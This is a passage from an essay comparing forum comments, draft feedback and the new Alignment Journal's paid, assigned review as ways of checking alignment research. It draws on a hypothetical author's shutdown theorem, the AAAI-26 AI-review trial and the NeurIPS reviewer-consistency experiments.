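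Shah was already giving feedback to authors, mostly on papers and in private. Making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because it would have to make sense to strangers with very different backgrounds and Shah would hold it to a higher standard. This is a strong practical argument for confidential review, since a specialist who won't comment publicly on Ines's theorem might still send her three blunt paragraphs privately.

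### Feedback on a draft

The LessWrong team's feedback on drafts is also private. The service began in 2021, and it is unclear whether it still runs as it did in 2023.

Feedback on a draft from the LessWrong team is a light kind of assigned review, because the editor who takes the draft has agreed to read it. An editor can tell Ines that her main claim doesn't appear until page 6, or that she uses "interfere" in two senses, and she can fix these problems before anyone votes. But a good editor may know nothing about shutdown, so a draft returned without objections is not evidence that her proof works.

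### The Alignment Journal

The most ambitious attempt to supply assigned review is the Alignment Journal, first announced in early 2026. Its organisers had already criticised forums for uneven feedback, and in their plans for the journal they add that forums lack depth, filtering and a form of certification that outsiders can understand. They also think public review makes authors and reviewers less honest and more combative, and leaves readers with a rambling conversation in which people settle a dispute only several pages after it began.

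They are almost as critical of conventional journals, which they think waste reviewers' expert work by publishing only the fact that a paper was accepted. They propose a "reviewer abstract", a few paragraphs written for readers by one reviewer and published beside the paper's own abstract. It covers the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work, and who should read it. Authors may ask for changes, and they can withdraw the paper if they find the result unacceptable.

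The organisers tried assigned review on papers from ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. One paper, by Demski, is about when an agent that follows updateless decision theory would choose not to modify itself. In his reviewer abstract, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann warns that the theorems rest on strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. He adds that the proofs may disappoint readers who want surprising mathematics, because the contribution is mainly conceptual. A reader of a comment thread would have to gather these points from a dozen comments, and possibly no one would have made them.

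The instructions to these reviewers resemble the definition of a substantive reply. Reviewers should describe a deficiency, not just call something weak, so that readers can judge for themselves. The organisers had feared quarrels with authors over the abstracts but reported very little conflict.

Reviewers are anonymous during review, and the journal plans to publish their names by default if it accepts the paper. The organisers acknowledge that a reviewer who unfairly gets a good paper rejected would therefore stay anonymous.

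Assigned review also pays reviewers. Under one proposed schedule, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent report. Each week before a four-week deadline adds $100, and the reviewer abstract adds $300. For Ines's ten pages, an ordinary report delivered a week early would earn $400. An excellent report delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,100.

The fee changes the decision of the specialist in the earlier example, who would not spend 100 minutes commenting on thirty pages of proofs for an expected return worth 48 minutes. The journal would pay at least $700 for a report on them. If the specialist values an hour at $150, that fee is worth 280 minutes, so the specialist would accept even if a full report took 210 minutes. The journal also pays whether or not there is a flaw to find, so reviewers don't have to guess beforehand whether the post will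 be worth the effort.

Paying reviewers can also cause problems. Reviewers may suspect that editors pay more for favourable reports, editors may favour their friends, and many government researchers and some foreign students can't accept the money. At ODYSSEY, where reviewers could earn up to $500, the first reports came promptly, but replies to authors after the conference were slow. The payment schedule had rewarded reports but not discussion. Authors can also be left without replies in a comment thread if a critic leaves after one comment.

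The Alignment Journal plans to use language models to suggest reviewers and to help editors spot checkable mistakes before sending a paper out for review, though people will still make the decisions. Reviewers may also get an AI-written report, but only after they have submitted their own, so that it doesn't steer them.

The organisers cite a large trial at AAAI-26, a general AI conference, which gave each of 22,977 submissions one review labelled as AI-generated. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, and one of the largest advantages was in finding technical errors. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to catch, and 49% said it had missed things people would catch. It was weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important. Each review cost less than a dollar and took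 less than a day, and models have improved considerably since. Ines can get that kind of check on her proof the same day, without needing an editor or an audience.

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could submit. Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesian post had waited more than five weeks for a comment, is one of the journal's eight senior editors. On the day of the announcement, the journal's homepage listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. The journal does not appear to have published any papers by early December, which is unsurprising when reviewers' reports alone may take four weeks.

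The Alignment Journal's rules suit Ines in some ways. Its scope includes theorems, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong", as well as counterexamples and failed attempts at formalisation. If her definition fails on the second program, a paper explaining why might still be in scope. But editors decline weak submissions without review, and a paper must be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. Authors must also post a preprint on a recognised server first. The best known, arXiv, often requires a first-time author to get an endorsement from an established one, which is awkward for Ines because her difficulty is that she doesn't know any.

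### Slow reviewers, scarce reviewers and split decisions

A participant in the discussion with Shah said that four months is considered a good turnaround at existing venues, and that reviewers there often know little about alignment and complain about side issues. The new journal is meant to take about a month from submission to publication, which is still slow compared with a comment that arrives the same afternoon.

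In one survey cited by The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), 75% of editors called finding reviewers the hardest part of their job. Conferences must also assign all their reviewers at once. The journal had reviewed its papers this way, and acknowledged that assignments ended up depending on who was available, not necessarily on who was an expert. It switched to taking submissions all year. Assigned review can thus guarantee an author a reply, but the reply may come from someone who doesn't know enough about the subject to give useful criticism.

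Even competent reviewers often disagree about what deserves publication. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted roughly 22 or 23 papers in every 100, and the other committee rejected about 13 of those, more than half. If the committees had chosen at random at the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed about 35 papers in every 100, so the reviewers did only moderately better than chance.

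The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and rerunning the process would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. The decisions were about as consistent as before, even though the field had become much larger.

These results weaken the last row of the table more than the others. Ines can learn little about her theorem from a rejection, and readers can infer less from an acceptance than they may suppose. But two committees can find the same flaw and disagree only about whether it is fatal. The experiments measured decisions, so they don't show how often reviewers miss an error in a proof. For an author without a supervisor, the reviewers' report is also more useful than the decision.

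### Ines's ten pages

Suppose Ines has a ten-page draft with the definition on page 1 and a gap in a lemma on page 8. She could post it on LessWrong or send it to two assigned reviewers.

Forty people read the first page of the post, and each has a 3% chance of thinking of the second program. One in twenty continues to page 8 and has a 20% chance of seeing the gap there. The two reviewers are specialists who read the whole post, and each has a 40% chance of thinking of the second program and a 60% chance of seeing the gap. Everybody works independently.

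| Fault | Thread, 40 readers | Thread, 400 readers | Two assigned reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second program | 70% | Almost certain | 64% |
| The gap on page 8 | 36% | 99% | 84% |

Because these numbers are invented, only the pattern is informative. Comment threads are good at catching faults near the beginning of a post, where many different people look, and a popular post can attract enough readers to find more faults than any two referees would. On an unpopular post, assigned reviewers are better at finding faults deep in the text. They are also more likely than commenters to catch a false statement about earlier theorems, such as the claim that every advanced system must have a utility function, because checking a cited theorem is dull work that few people do for a stranger.

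LessWrong commenters are probably more likely than journal reviewers to tell Ines that the problem itself is misconceived. Reviewers tend to accept the question and examine the answer, while commenters feel free to ask why anyone would want the theorem. Neither group is reliable if every critic shares an assumption with her. A reviewer from another field might notice it, which is one reason the new journal looks for referees outside the alignment community.

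She can use both open comments and assigned review. The journal forbids publication in another journal or conference but encourages preprints, so she could post page 1 on LessWrong with her question about Definition 1, wait a week or two, and submit the ten pages only if no one finds a serious flaw in the definition. The two specialists would then spend their time on the lemma rather than on a flaw that a stranger could have found quickly.
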